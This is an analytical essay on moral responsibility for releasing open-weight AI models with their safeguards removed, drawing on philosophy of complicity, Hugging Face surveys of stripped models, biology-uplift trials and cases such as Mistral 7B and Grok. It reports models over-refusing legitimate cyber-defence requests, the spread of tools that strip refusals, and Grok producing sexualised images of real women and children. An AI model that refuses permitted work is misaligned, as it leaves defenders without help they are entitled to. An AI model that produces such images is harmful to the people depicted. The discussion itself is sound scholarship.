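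He thinks sellers should presume that a sale will make a difference, because customers usually have a reason for choosing one supplier over another, such as price or quality. The same presumption makes sense for models. Someone who downloads a new stripped model when hundreds of older ones are available probably expects it to work better.

To overcome the presumption, an arms seller would need to know how much its rivals can supply, when, at what price, and whether they might withdraw. Likewise, a publisher who knows that similar models exist would still need to know whether they are as capable, whether they write well in the swindler's language, whether they run on an ordinary computer, and whether hosts are likely to take them down.

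Few publishers have evidence that the harm would have happened anyway. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what people already have. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a partial exception. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. These results support a claim of equivalence for one kind of task.

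A closed model with the same score is not fully equivalent to an open-weight one, because its owner can refuse a request or close an account. This limits the defence for the most advanced open-weight releases, which may have only closed rivals. Casper and colleagues cite research that puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If another developer would have released an equivalent eight months later, the release has mainly brought the harm forward. At five frauds a month, it would add about 40 frauds. That is far fewer than users will eventually commit with the model, but 40 people would still lose their savings.

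Christensen also distinguishes sellers who sell only when they expect it to make no difference from those who would sell regardless. A developer that published its previous model when nothing comparable existed is probably in the second group. If so, it came up with its argument about rival models after deciding to publish. The argument does little to explain that decision, though it may still be correct.

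### Thirty offenders or a hundred

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 offenders each use a released model to defraud one person. Without it, 60 would have used another model, 10 would have removed a model's safeguards themselves, and 30 would have given up. The release therefore adds 30 frauds, although the publisher's model was used in all 100.

The publisher is to blame for 30 of the 100 frauds if blame depends on the difference he made, and for all 100 if it depends on what he contributed to. The gap is wider when more offenders could have switched to another model. If 95 would have switched and 5 would have given up, he is to blame for only 5 frauds on the first view, but still for all 100 on the second.

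The case of Franz supports counting all 100 victims, but someone deciding whether to publish should count only 30, because keeping the model private would protect only those 30. The benefits of release therefore have to outweigh their losses. The negligence calculation should also use the smaller figure, because a safeguard can't avert harm that would have happened anyway. But if the release was unjustified, the publisher can't claim he had nothing to do with the other 70 victims' losses, because he supplied the means in their cases too. The 30 have a stronger claim to compensation, since only they would have kept their savings if the model had stayed private, though in practice it may be impossible to identify them.

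Counting offenders can also understate the difference a release makes, because the substitutes they would have used may be less effective. Suppose instead that each offender cheats ten people with the new model. Those who would have used another model would have cheated eight people each, and those who would have removed a model's safeguards themselves would have cheated nine, because removing safeguards takes time.

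| Without the release, the offender would have | Offenders | Victims with the release | Victims without it | Added victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used another model | 60 | 600 | 480 | 120 |
| Stripped a model himself | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Given up | 30 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 570 | 430 |

The release now adds 43 percent of the harm instead of 30 percent, although exactly the same people would have given up.

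The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can greatly increase the total risk even if each adds an acceptable amount. For example, ten releases that each raise the risk by 5 percent raise it by 63 percent altogether. Each publisher compares its model with a baseline that earlier releases have already raised.

### When nobody seems to make a difference

Several publishers may each be right that withdrawing their own model would prevent nothing. In a similar case from Barry and Øverland's *Responding to Global Poverty*, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people tip garden waste into the lake, the water rises and Robinson drowns. He would have drowned even without Tom's load.

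Barry and Øverland think Tom has a reason to hold back because he might be one of the people whose waste drowns Robinson. Suppose forty loads are enough to drown him. If people tip their waste one at a time, the first forty loads drown him and the last eleven contribute nothing. If they all tip at once, every load helps to raise the water. The strength of Tom's reason depends on how likely he is to contribute and how bad the result would be, and other considerations can outweigh it. For example, Tom may tip his waste if he has to in order to save his own life.

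*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) raises three objections to this view. First, the view gives someone who knows he will arrive too late to contribute no reason to hold back, although it still seems wrong for him to join in. Second, fairly modest benefits may outweigh a small chance of contributing. Third, it is unclear what is wrong with belonging to a group that causes harm when one's own contribution is tiny. For example, a woman who drives a gas-guzzling car for fun may at most make countless people imperceptibly thirstier in a drought.

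These objections are weaker when we apply the view to a model release. A publisher can't know that his model will arrive too late, since swindlers may prefer the newest one. His contribution also isn't tiny when a swindler uses the model, because it wrote all the letters. He is therefore among the people who contributed to all 100 frauds, even if 70 would have happened without him. The second objection still applies, because the benefits of a release can be large.

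Shelly Kagan offers a reason to hold back that depends only on consequences. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens whenever it has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group whose last purchase triggers an order. On average, each purchase causes one chicken's death. Similarly, a publisher might upload the stripped model that leads a host to stop policing such models. Kagan admits that his argument fails when people know they will make no difference. If 67 customers each know that the total is 67, none of them could change the order by staying at home.

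### How many people are stripping models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether somebody else would have stripped a model. The researchers searched Hugging Face for stripped models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and had an AI model sort the 17,727 results. They counted 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. Most repackagers compress a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer. A similar search of GitHub found 1,643 applications that use or recommend stripped models. The classifier labelled 411 of these, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, for example because their makers designed them for fraud or hacking. The rest could serve good or bad purposes.

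At least 1,055 publishers had stripped safeguards from models, and 61 percent of them had published only one such model. With so many people doing this, anyone who strips a popular model can plausibly say that somebody else would have done it. Stripped models are also hard to get rid of because other people copy them. One account that had published 936 repackaged copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, other people's copies of its models still circulate.

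Repackagers are harder to replace than modifiers, since three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. If all three stopped, others might eventually take over, but the supply of models that ordinary people can run would probably fall for a while. The claim that somebody else would have done the same is therefore weaker for a repackager than for a modifier.

Modifiers published about 89 original stripped models a month until late 2025, when a new program let people remove refusals without knowing how a model works inside. The average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The program accounted for just over half of the new models in early 2026, which suggests that production by other methods had also grown, although many modifiers did not state on their models' pages which program they used. The number of modifiers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

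This increase counts against the idea that everyone who wants a model without safeguards will make one even if it's hard. Many people seem to have started removing safeguards only when it became easy. Someone who makes removal easier therefore can't fairly excuse himself by pointing to the people who started as a result.

Ease of use seems to matter even more for applications. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before removing safeguards became easier, at about the time that a service that made models easy to install matured. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention that service, while only 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The timing suggests that a model can be public for some time before many people can use it, and that whoever makes it convenient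 may add more risk than the person who removed its safeguards. It does not prove that the service caused the growth, since models also improved during those months.

10a Labs had no human check the classifier's work and did not measure its error rate, so the figure of 25 percent is uncertain. The researchers also counted pages on the site, some of which may be duplicates, and many of the models were small. Most importantly, they did not study what offenders would have done without a particular release, so we can't tell from their figures how many belong with the 60 who would have used another model and how many with the 30 who would have given up.

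### What models add to public information

Researchers can test the claim that everything in a model is already public with a simple experiment, in which one group gets the internet, another gets the internet and a model, and the researchers compare how well they do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. All of them had the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers.

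Four people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). This result appears to support the publisher's defence, but the group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models might therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

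The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also provided the laboratory and materials, which a wrongdoer would have to obtain. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

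In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when the work took place entirely on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without models on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study was small, with 10 people from outside science and 47 with a scientific or technical background, and it tested their answers to difficult questions rather than lab work such as growing cells. But fraud is also done on a computer, so this kind of result may be more relevant to it.

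Almost 90 percent of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This gives some support to a publisher's claim that safeguarded models are already adequate substitutes for his. It is weaker evidence about a company that bans users for fraud, because the participants used the models through a tool that the researchers provided rather than through ordinary customer accounts that a company could close.

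The difference between the two studies may be partly due to bad advice from the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the Hong trial. In one task, 56 people with models had seemed to choose the right materials but only 12 then succeeded, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41 percent) rather than 12 in 56 (21 percent). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

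Both experiments compare people who have models with people who have none, so they measure what all the models add together. A publisher in late 2026 needs a different comparison, because a scammer who can't get the newest model still has all the older ones. To find out what one release adds, researchers would have to give both groups the older models and give only one group the new model.

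## Weighing the reasons for releasing a less-restricted model

A release that adds thirty frauds may still be justified if it does enough good. People who defend less-restricted models can point to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, after which the company had to analyze more than 17,000 events in the attacking agents' logs. It first tried leading closed models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Because the logs were full of real attack commands, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish a person responding to an attack from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

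Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

### Lawful work that refusals block

Other defenders have had the same trouble. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from an American contest in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them, including 43.8 percent of requests for help closing off a system's weaknesses and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software. Students who said they were authorised were refused more often than the rest (21.8 percent against 11.6 percent), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

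The study tested three models from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague advice as a refusal. Their results also suggest a remedy that doesn't require removing refusals altogether. The strictest model refused 19.5 percent of the requests, while an open-weight model that still had its refusals refused only 6.6 percent.

Newer models still have this problem. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI admits in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its filters can block legitimate defensive work.

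### The wider case for openness

The broadest case for open-weight models is Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 200 companies and organisations have signed, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories argue that such models let small firms and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, and that competition stops the gains from AI being concentrated in "a few hands". They also say that customers can avoid depending on a single supplier, outside researchers can examine a model for faults, and defenders can match the tools that attackers already have. They accept that nobody can recall the weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

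The US government report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) gives privacy as another reason for release. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own computers does not have to share its records with the developer.

For many people in open-source software, the user's freedom is in itself a reason to release a less-restricted model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) summarises the Open Source Initiative's influential definition of open-source AI, which requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to modify it for any purpose. Weidmann, whose program removes refusals from models, similarly objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. His objection is strongest when a company answers to a government that bans certain subjects. If a student asks a model about a massacre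 that her government denies, a refusal protects only the government.

Most of these benefits come from publishing the weights and don't require a model without refusals. A hospital can keep its records private using a model that won't help with fraud, and a start-up can build a cheap product on one. The letter is therefore a good defence for a developer that publishes a safeguarded model knowing that others will remove the safeguards. It is a much weaker defence for a developer that never added refusals or a modifier who removed them. They must justify their choice by the work that refusals block, the freedom of users, or research that needs a model without refusals, such as tests of what malicious users could do with a model.

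### How much benefit is enough

How good a publisher's reasons must be depends on whether he did, enabled or allowed the harm. Barry and Øverland's cart cases concerned what a person must give up to avoid doing, enabling or allowing harm, and Barry applies the same idea to benefits in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*. The stricter a responsibility is, the harder it is to justify violating it by the good that would result.

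Suppose a release adds 30 frauds but helps banks prevent 60 others. If the publisher had merely allowed the 30, he would hardly need the 60 to justify himself. It might be enough that stopping the frauds would have required a large sacrifice from him. If he had committed the 30 himself, preventing 60 would not come close to justifying them. Releasing the model enables the frauds, which lies between allowing and committing them. Barry and Øverland accept a similar trade when they hold that someone may take an obstacle that would have saved one motorist and use it to save two.

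A publisher should still want a larger margin than two to one. Barry calls knowingly giving others the means of doing harm "a particularly problematic way of contributing". The figures are also usually the publisher's own estimates, and people who want to publish a model tend to find its benefits easy to imagine.

Whoever releases a model must also consider how it could help attackers. In a statement responding to the letter, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. Amodei's company sells closed models, and many of the letter's signatories profit from open ones, but his point about biology does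 not depend on his motives.

The balance of reasons for and against release differs between fields because the available defences differ. OpenAI says that one of its models found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system. Once the developers fix them, everyone who installs the update is safer. No equivalent update can protect a lonely pensioner from a fraudulent letter that appears to come from her bank. Evidence that unrestricted models help to secure software therefore doesn't show that they help to prevent fraud.

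### Who takes the risk

Even when the benefits of releasing a model are larger than the harms, the benefits and harms may fall on different people. Biologists have faced this problem with gain-of-function research, which can make germs more infectious or deadly in order to learn how to fight them. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US government, Selgelid (2016) says that such research is harder to accept when its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or when nobody compensates those it harms. He treats these as matters of degree, so a project can do badly on one and still be acceptable overall.

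A swindler who downloads a model may have accepted its licence, but the woman he cheats out of her savings never agreed to the risk, and no publisher could ask everyone who might be cheated. The lack of consent alone can't make a release wrong. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking each of them, and we accept this partly because most people benefit from roads and nearly everyone has a say in the rules.

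The woman gets some benefit from a release that helps banks secure their systems. She bears the same risk of fraud from a release that lets hobbyists write more violent stories, but gets nothing in return. So the publisher of the second model needs a stronger case than its total benefit would suggest.

Selgelid argues that when individuals haven't consented to a risk, policy should reflect the public's values and how much risk people want to take. It would be absurd to require a vote before a student publishes a small model. But the more people a release could hurt, the stranger it is for one company, or one person with an account on a hosting site, to decide for everyone.

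If Barry is right, a publisher who was justified in releasing a model may still owe compensation to victims of fraud committed with it. Barry imagines that Susan and many others dump waste in a river and together harm Sally, who lives downstream. He thinks Susan would owe Sally compensation even if needing to keep her job justified the dumping. A publisher will rarely be able to find the victims, but a company that earns money from a release could contribute to a fund for victims of fraud.

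### Whether a safer route would do

A benefit can't justify a risk that wasn't needed to achieve it. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take this requirement from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of the ethics of medical experiments. They write that an experiment that endangers life must offer humanitarian benefits that sufficiently offset the risk and that no safer method could achieve.

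To weigh the benefit of releasing an unrestricted model, we should ask what the model is for and whether something else would serve that purpose as well. A publisher could truthfully say that only an unrestricted download lets everybody download an unrestricted model, but that describes the release rather than its benefit. Evans (2018) similarly points out, in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, that different experiments can promote the same values.

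| Purpose | Safer route | What the safer route fails to provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing a company's security | Vetted access to a hosted model | Help with records that must not leave the company |
| Studying how refusals work | Publishing the model with its refusals, or giving a stripped copy to named researchers | Easy access for researchers without connections |
| Answering lawful questions in medicine or fiction | Removing only the refusals that get in the way | Very little |
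| Escaping a government's censorship | Restoring only the forbidden subjects | Very little |
| Competing with large firms | Publishing the weights with refusals | Very little |
| Using a model for any purpose without permission | None | The whole benefit |

Vetted access means that a company gives a less-restricted model only to people it has checked. OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has two levels. The lower level gives defenders the standard model without the separate filters that screen requests about hacking, and the higher level gives them a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors what they do and makes them sign legal statements.

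The company tested the models on advanced requests, such as how to get past a login. The standard model completed 1.5 percent of them, and removing its filters raised this only to 2 percent because the model was still trained to refuse. The specialised model completed 95 percent. A publisher who removes a model's safeguards and releases it publicly can therefore no longer claim that defenders have no other way to get a model for most security testing.

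Staged release widens access gradually, so problems can appear while few people have the model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) recommend it, along with special access for researchers and auditors, as a way to get many of the benefits of openness with less risk. It works best if the developer is willing to stop the release when problems appear, because a company that will publish the weights on an announced date whatever it learns has only postponed the risk.

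A research licence is the weakest alternative if anyone can download the model by agreeing to it, because, as NTIA notes, use restrictions can be hard to enforce. It becomes useful when the publisher also checks who is requesting the model.

Vetted access can't serve every purpose. Hugging Face chose to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines partly so that attack data, including the stolen passwords and keys it mentioned, would stay inside the company. A hosted model could not have offered that, even if it refused very few requests. Hosted access can also disappear. The Next Web reported that a US export-control order covered two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that Anthropic switched both off worldwide because enforcing a rule about nationality on a shared service was impractical. A hospital that relied on one of them would have had to replace it quickly. Vetting can also exclude people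 who need to hide their identity, such as a dissident who can't safely send her passport to a company that might have to show it to her government.

These people need their own copy of the weights, which is a good reason to publish open-weight models but not to remove every refusal. The dissident needs a model that will discuss the massacre, and Hugging Face needed one that would read attack commands. Neither needed a model that would help defraud pensioners by impersonating their bank. Someone could still strip the remaining refusals, but keeping them would at least hinder swindlers who don't know how to remove them.

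Every safer route limits the freedom to use a model for any purpose without permission, so this is the only reason for release that no safer route can fully serve. People who value this freedom highly will find the necessity test unfair. But this freedom includes using a model for fraud, which nobody has a claim to. The legitimate part is the freedom to use a model for any lawful purpose without asking first, and removing only some refusals would protect most of that.

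### Whether a tool is neutral

Publishers often answer these arguments by saying that a model is just a tool. Widder, Nafus and colleagues examined this view in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022) by interviewing eleven members of a project that made free software for deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. Some compared themselves to people who make paint or image-editing software, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture. They also appealed to "Freedom 0", the free-software movement's principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose.

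A tool's design makes some uses easier than others, although the comparison is correct that people choose how to use it. One member said that people who wanted to make abusive pornography mostly cared about the result, not how the software worked, so built-in restrictions "would stop a lot of people already". Skilled programmers would still get round them.

The project's leaders acted as though their software played some part in its misuse. They publicly opposed unethical uses and banned people who asked for help with pornography. Unlike someone who only makes paint, one leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography. He tried not to read those details because he wanted to use the reports to improve the software.

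The leaders' better argument against building in a filter was that users would copy the code, remove the filter and move to a version whose community had no ethical rules, leaving everybody worse off. This prediction could be true, and it doesn't depend on tools being neutral. It conflicts with the member's claim that restrictions would stop many people. The leaders could have tested the prediction by adding a filter and seeing how many users left.

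The project also shows how unevenly the risks of openness can fall, since the men who were free to use the software were mostly not the people harmed by it. All eleven people Widder and colleagues interviewed were men. A 2019 study they cite found that 96 percent of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent, and that nearly all of it depicted famous women.

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) criticizes "open-source exceptionalism", the view that generative AI is ethical or legal simply because it is open source. He argues that talk of "democratization" and "innovation" has won open models exemptions that closed systems don't get, while open models have not really broken the power of the largest firms. He would hold everyone to the same legal and ethical standards, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial scientific research.

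The same standard can require different conduct from different developers. Because an open-weight developer can't monitor its model after release, it has to take more care before it publishes. A developer who calls this unfair is asking to be treated as if it had taken precautions that its own decision to publish the weights made impossible.

However, we can hold publishers to a high moral standard without banning their models. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source project Drupal, argues that governments should normally allow publication. He would let them block a release only with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He does not count ordinary fraud as catastrophic. That may be a sensible rule for governments, which can abuse a power to censor software. But a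 publisher can pass his test and still act wrongly, because helping people steal is wrong even if the government should allow the release.

### Releases that people expect to kill

One argument for openness is that releasing a model can be justified even if it may lead to many deaths. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a 2025 essay, considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which it says killed about 30 million people. It still concludes that the benefits of releasing such models are probably greater than the harms.

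The essay defends releasing less-restricted models on the grounds that it lowers the risk of future AI systems escaping human control. Open weights, it argues, help researchers outside the big companies study how to make AI safe, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The essay does not rely on cheaper products or competition to justify such releases, and it says the deaths would make them harmful overall without some larger benefit. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of people.

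Twenty percent of a world population of about 8 billion is 1.6 billion deaths. A release that reduced this number by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of the expected deaths. But a release that increased the danger by the same fraction, perhaps by helping more people build powerful AI, would double the year's expected toll. Nobody can measure effects this small, and the essay itself calls the benefit "pretty uncertain".

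The estimate of deaths is uncertain too. An added 0.1 percent chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, not 100,000. The essay says the added chance is somewhat higher than 0.1 percent, but it would have to be about 0.33 percent to reach 100,000 through pandemics of that size. One reader replied that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive methods available to them. The author answered that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough.

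A defender of the release might say that it is in everyone's interest, including the victims'. By the essay's figures, each person would face about a 1 in 80,000 chance of dying from the release each year, in return for a lower chance of dying in a later disaster. If that reduction were larger than the added risk, a well-informed person might accept the trade. But people have not been given the choice, and the trade depends on a forecast of an AI takeover that many would reject. The essay partly acknowledges this problem, saying that a company publishing such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

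The essay also stops short of advocating for these releases, and says they would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help. It says developers should leave virology out of the training data, which it guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be. By the essay's figures, a developer that skipped this step would be risking at least 50,000 lives a year to save itself some trouble.

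The necessity test is the best reply. Another reader pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models then available and mostly worked with much smaller ones. The author agreed that further open releases might not matter, though he expected researchers to use larger models in time. If small models are enough for most of the research, developers can publish those and keep the dangerous ones private. He also accepted that open weights would be much less beneficial if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. A company that could provide that access, but instead publishes a model it expects to kill people, can't justify the release by citing those researchers' needs.

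## Dividing blame among developer, modifier, host and user in actual cases

When several people have a part in one fraud, the compensation they owe is roughly a fixed total that can be divided among them, but the blame is not. A woman who lost 20,000 dollars can't recover more than that, so whatever the host pays her reduces what the developer owes.

Blomberg rejects the pie model because the total amount of blame isn't fixed. If two men who have never met set fire to opposite ends of the same barn, and either fire would have destroyed it, neither deserves only half of an arsonist's blame. Otherwise, criminals could reduce their guilt by recruiting accomplices. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, calls the result abundance. He thinks many people are usually responsible for harm caused by AI, whereas many other writers worry that nobody will be.

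This does not make everyone involved equally responsible, and philosophers disagree about how to tell them apart.

### Degrees of contribution

*Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman 2021) objects to the way criminal law treats people who help others commit crimes. Courts have held that someone can be guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while he empties a till, and of making illegal liquor for bringing the distiller his lunch. Kaiserman would convict helpers of a separate, lesser crime of contributing to a harm, with a sentence that reflects how much they contributed.

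Like Mackie, Kaiserman treats a cause as a necessary part of a group of events that were together enough to produce the effect. But he says an event caused the effect only if it was enough by itself, and otherwise merely contributed to causing it. In his main example, a trader sells a gun to a man she knows is planning a murder, and he commits it. Pulling the trigger was enough to kill the victim, so the murderer is fully responsible. Selling the gun was not enough, because the buyer could still have lost it or changed his mind, so the trader is partially responsible, which does not reduce the murderer's responsibility.

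A person can be responsible for contributing to a harm even if it might have happened without them. In *State v. Tally*, an American case from 1894, four brothers rode off to kill a man, and Tally stopped a telegraph operator from warning him. Nobody could prove that the warning would have saved the man, but it would have given him a chance, and the court held Tally responsible for taking that chance away. Similarly, a model's refusal to help a swindler gives the victim a chance, even if the swindler might have found a way around it.

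Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by dividing the probability of the effect given that cause by the sum of the same probabilities for all the causes in the group. Suppose a determined swindler needs an unrestricted model and a list of a bank's customers in order to cheat them. One person publishes the model and another sells him the list. The table shows how their contributions depend on how easily he could have got the model and the list elsewhere.

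| Chance of getting a model elsewhere | Chance of getting a list elsewhere | Publisher's contribution | List seller's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the swindler has a 10 percent chance of success with only the publisher's model, because he still needs a list. With only the list, he has a 90 percent chance, because models are easy to find. The publisher's contribution is therefore 10 divided by 100, or one tenth.

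This offers a compromise on whether a publisher is to blame for 30 frauds or for all 100. He contributed to all 100, but less where the offender could easily have found another model. One weakness is that the measure compares the suppliers with each other and doesn't measure how much harm either of them added. In the third row, the swindler had an 81 percent chance of getting both things without either supplier, and in the fourth he had a 1 percent chance, yet the publisher's contribution is the same in both.

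It also seems to assign too little responsibility to suppliers in a crowded market. If ten shops are all ready to arm a murderer, each one's readiness reduces the others' contributions. Kaiserman can reply that contribution is only one part of responsibility, and that a shop is still highly culpable if it knows about the planned murder.

### Authorising what someone else does

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, thinks we need no special theory to explain why most helpers are responsible. Someone who gives a robber a gun, for example, is responsible for the robbery because he culpably helped to bring it about. Cases where a person's help made no difference are harder.

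In one example, a villain asks other criminals for donations to hire an assassin. Hundreds of small sums arrive, far more than he needs, so no single donation makes a difference. Bazargan-Forward thinks every donor is still answerable for the murder, because the villain promised to use the money for it and the donors, by accepting his promise, authorised him to act for them.

On this view, authorisation can make people answerable for acts they did not cause. In one example, a disabled woman asks a friend to tidy her front yard, and the friend agrees. Later the friend drives past an ugly yard, tidies it without realising it is the woman's, and carelessly ruins the neighbours' orchids. Bazargan-Forward says that the woman must help to pay for the orchids, although her request did not cause the friend to tidy the yard. Many people will find this hard to believe, and the case of the donors is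 much more persuasive.

Authorisation is stronger when both sides see one as acting for the other, when more is at stake and when the agreement is firmer. For example, a signed contract to guard someone's life creates a stronger relation than a casual promise to do some gardening.

Very few model releases involve authorisation of this kind. A swindler who downloads a model is not acting for its publisher and has made no promise to commit fraud. A developer who grants an open licence permits others to modify the model but doesn't ask them to. The theory applies more naturally to people who commission a modification. If a gang pays a modifier to strip a model for fraud, the gang is answerable for his work. Hundreds of donors who each send him five dollars for the same purpose are answerable too, even if he would have had enough money without any one of them.

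On Bazargan-Forward's account, a publisher could still be directly answerable for helping wrongdoers with whom it has no agreement. A woman who secretly distracts the police during a bank robbery is answerable in this way for helping the robbers.

### Responsibility without intention

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi considers harms that a network of agents causes through many small actions, none of which is good or bad in itself. He proposes that every agent who contributed to the harm should bear full responsibility by default, whatever they intended, though the default can be overridden. He borrows partly from strict liability, the legal rule that can make a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful.

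The aim is to give everyone a reason to correct the network. A host can't excuse itself from acting on the grounds that it didn't train the model, nor can a developer on the grounds that it didn't store it. This is an attractive account of who should help prevent the next fraud, but it doesn't settle who is to blame, because a person can be responsible in Floridi's sense without being at fault. It also fits some releases badly, since selling a model to a known swindler is not a morally neutral act.

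The questions about duty, intention and justification are therefore still necessary when we judge actual releases.

### Mistral 7B

Mistral AI, a French start-up, published the small model Mistral 7B in September 2023 under a licence that allows almost any use. The company said in its announcement that the version trained to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism, and that Mistral hoped to work with other developers on guardrails. The news site 404 Media soon reported that the model would give detailed instructions for murder.

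Mistral supplied the model and so enabled whatever harm people did with it. It also had some duty to train the model to refuse harmful requests, because it had created the risk and was already training the model to follow instructions. It can't claim to have overlooked refusals, since it announced that they were missing.

The company's paper *Mistral 7B* (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) soon offered a partial remedy, a short text that users could place before a conversation. The model declined all 175 unsafe requests in a test when given this text, though its score on a general test of conversation fell from 6.84 to 6.58. The text helped a shop that wanted a polite assistant but did not stop a swindler, who could leave it out.

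The best defence of releasing Mistral 7B is that it added little risk. Two months earlier, Meta had published Llama 2, which included larger models without refusal training. Mistral 7B was easier to run, so it probably helped a few people who would otherwise have given up, but it was far less capable than the models of 2026. It also gave researchers and small firms a good free model. Publishing it was probably justified, and leaving refusals out of the instruction-following version was a minor fault. Mistral's candour counts in its favour, because anyone building a product knew they had to supply their own safeguards.

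Mistral signed international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and in November it launched a moderation service that screens text for customers. These steps don't affect the copies of Mistral 7B that people already had. They also don't prove that the company was badly at fault in 2023, since a precaution can become more necessary as models improve.

### Grok's image editing

In the next case, the developer ran the model itself. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared nearly naked. Grok often posted the results publicly under the original pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show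 children.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation three days later. On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

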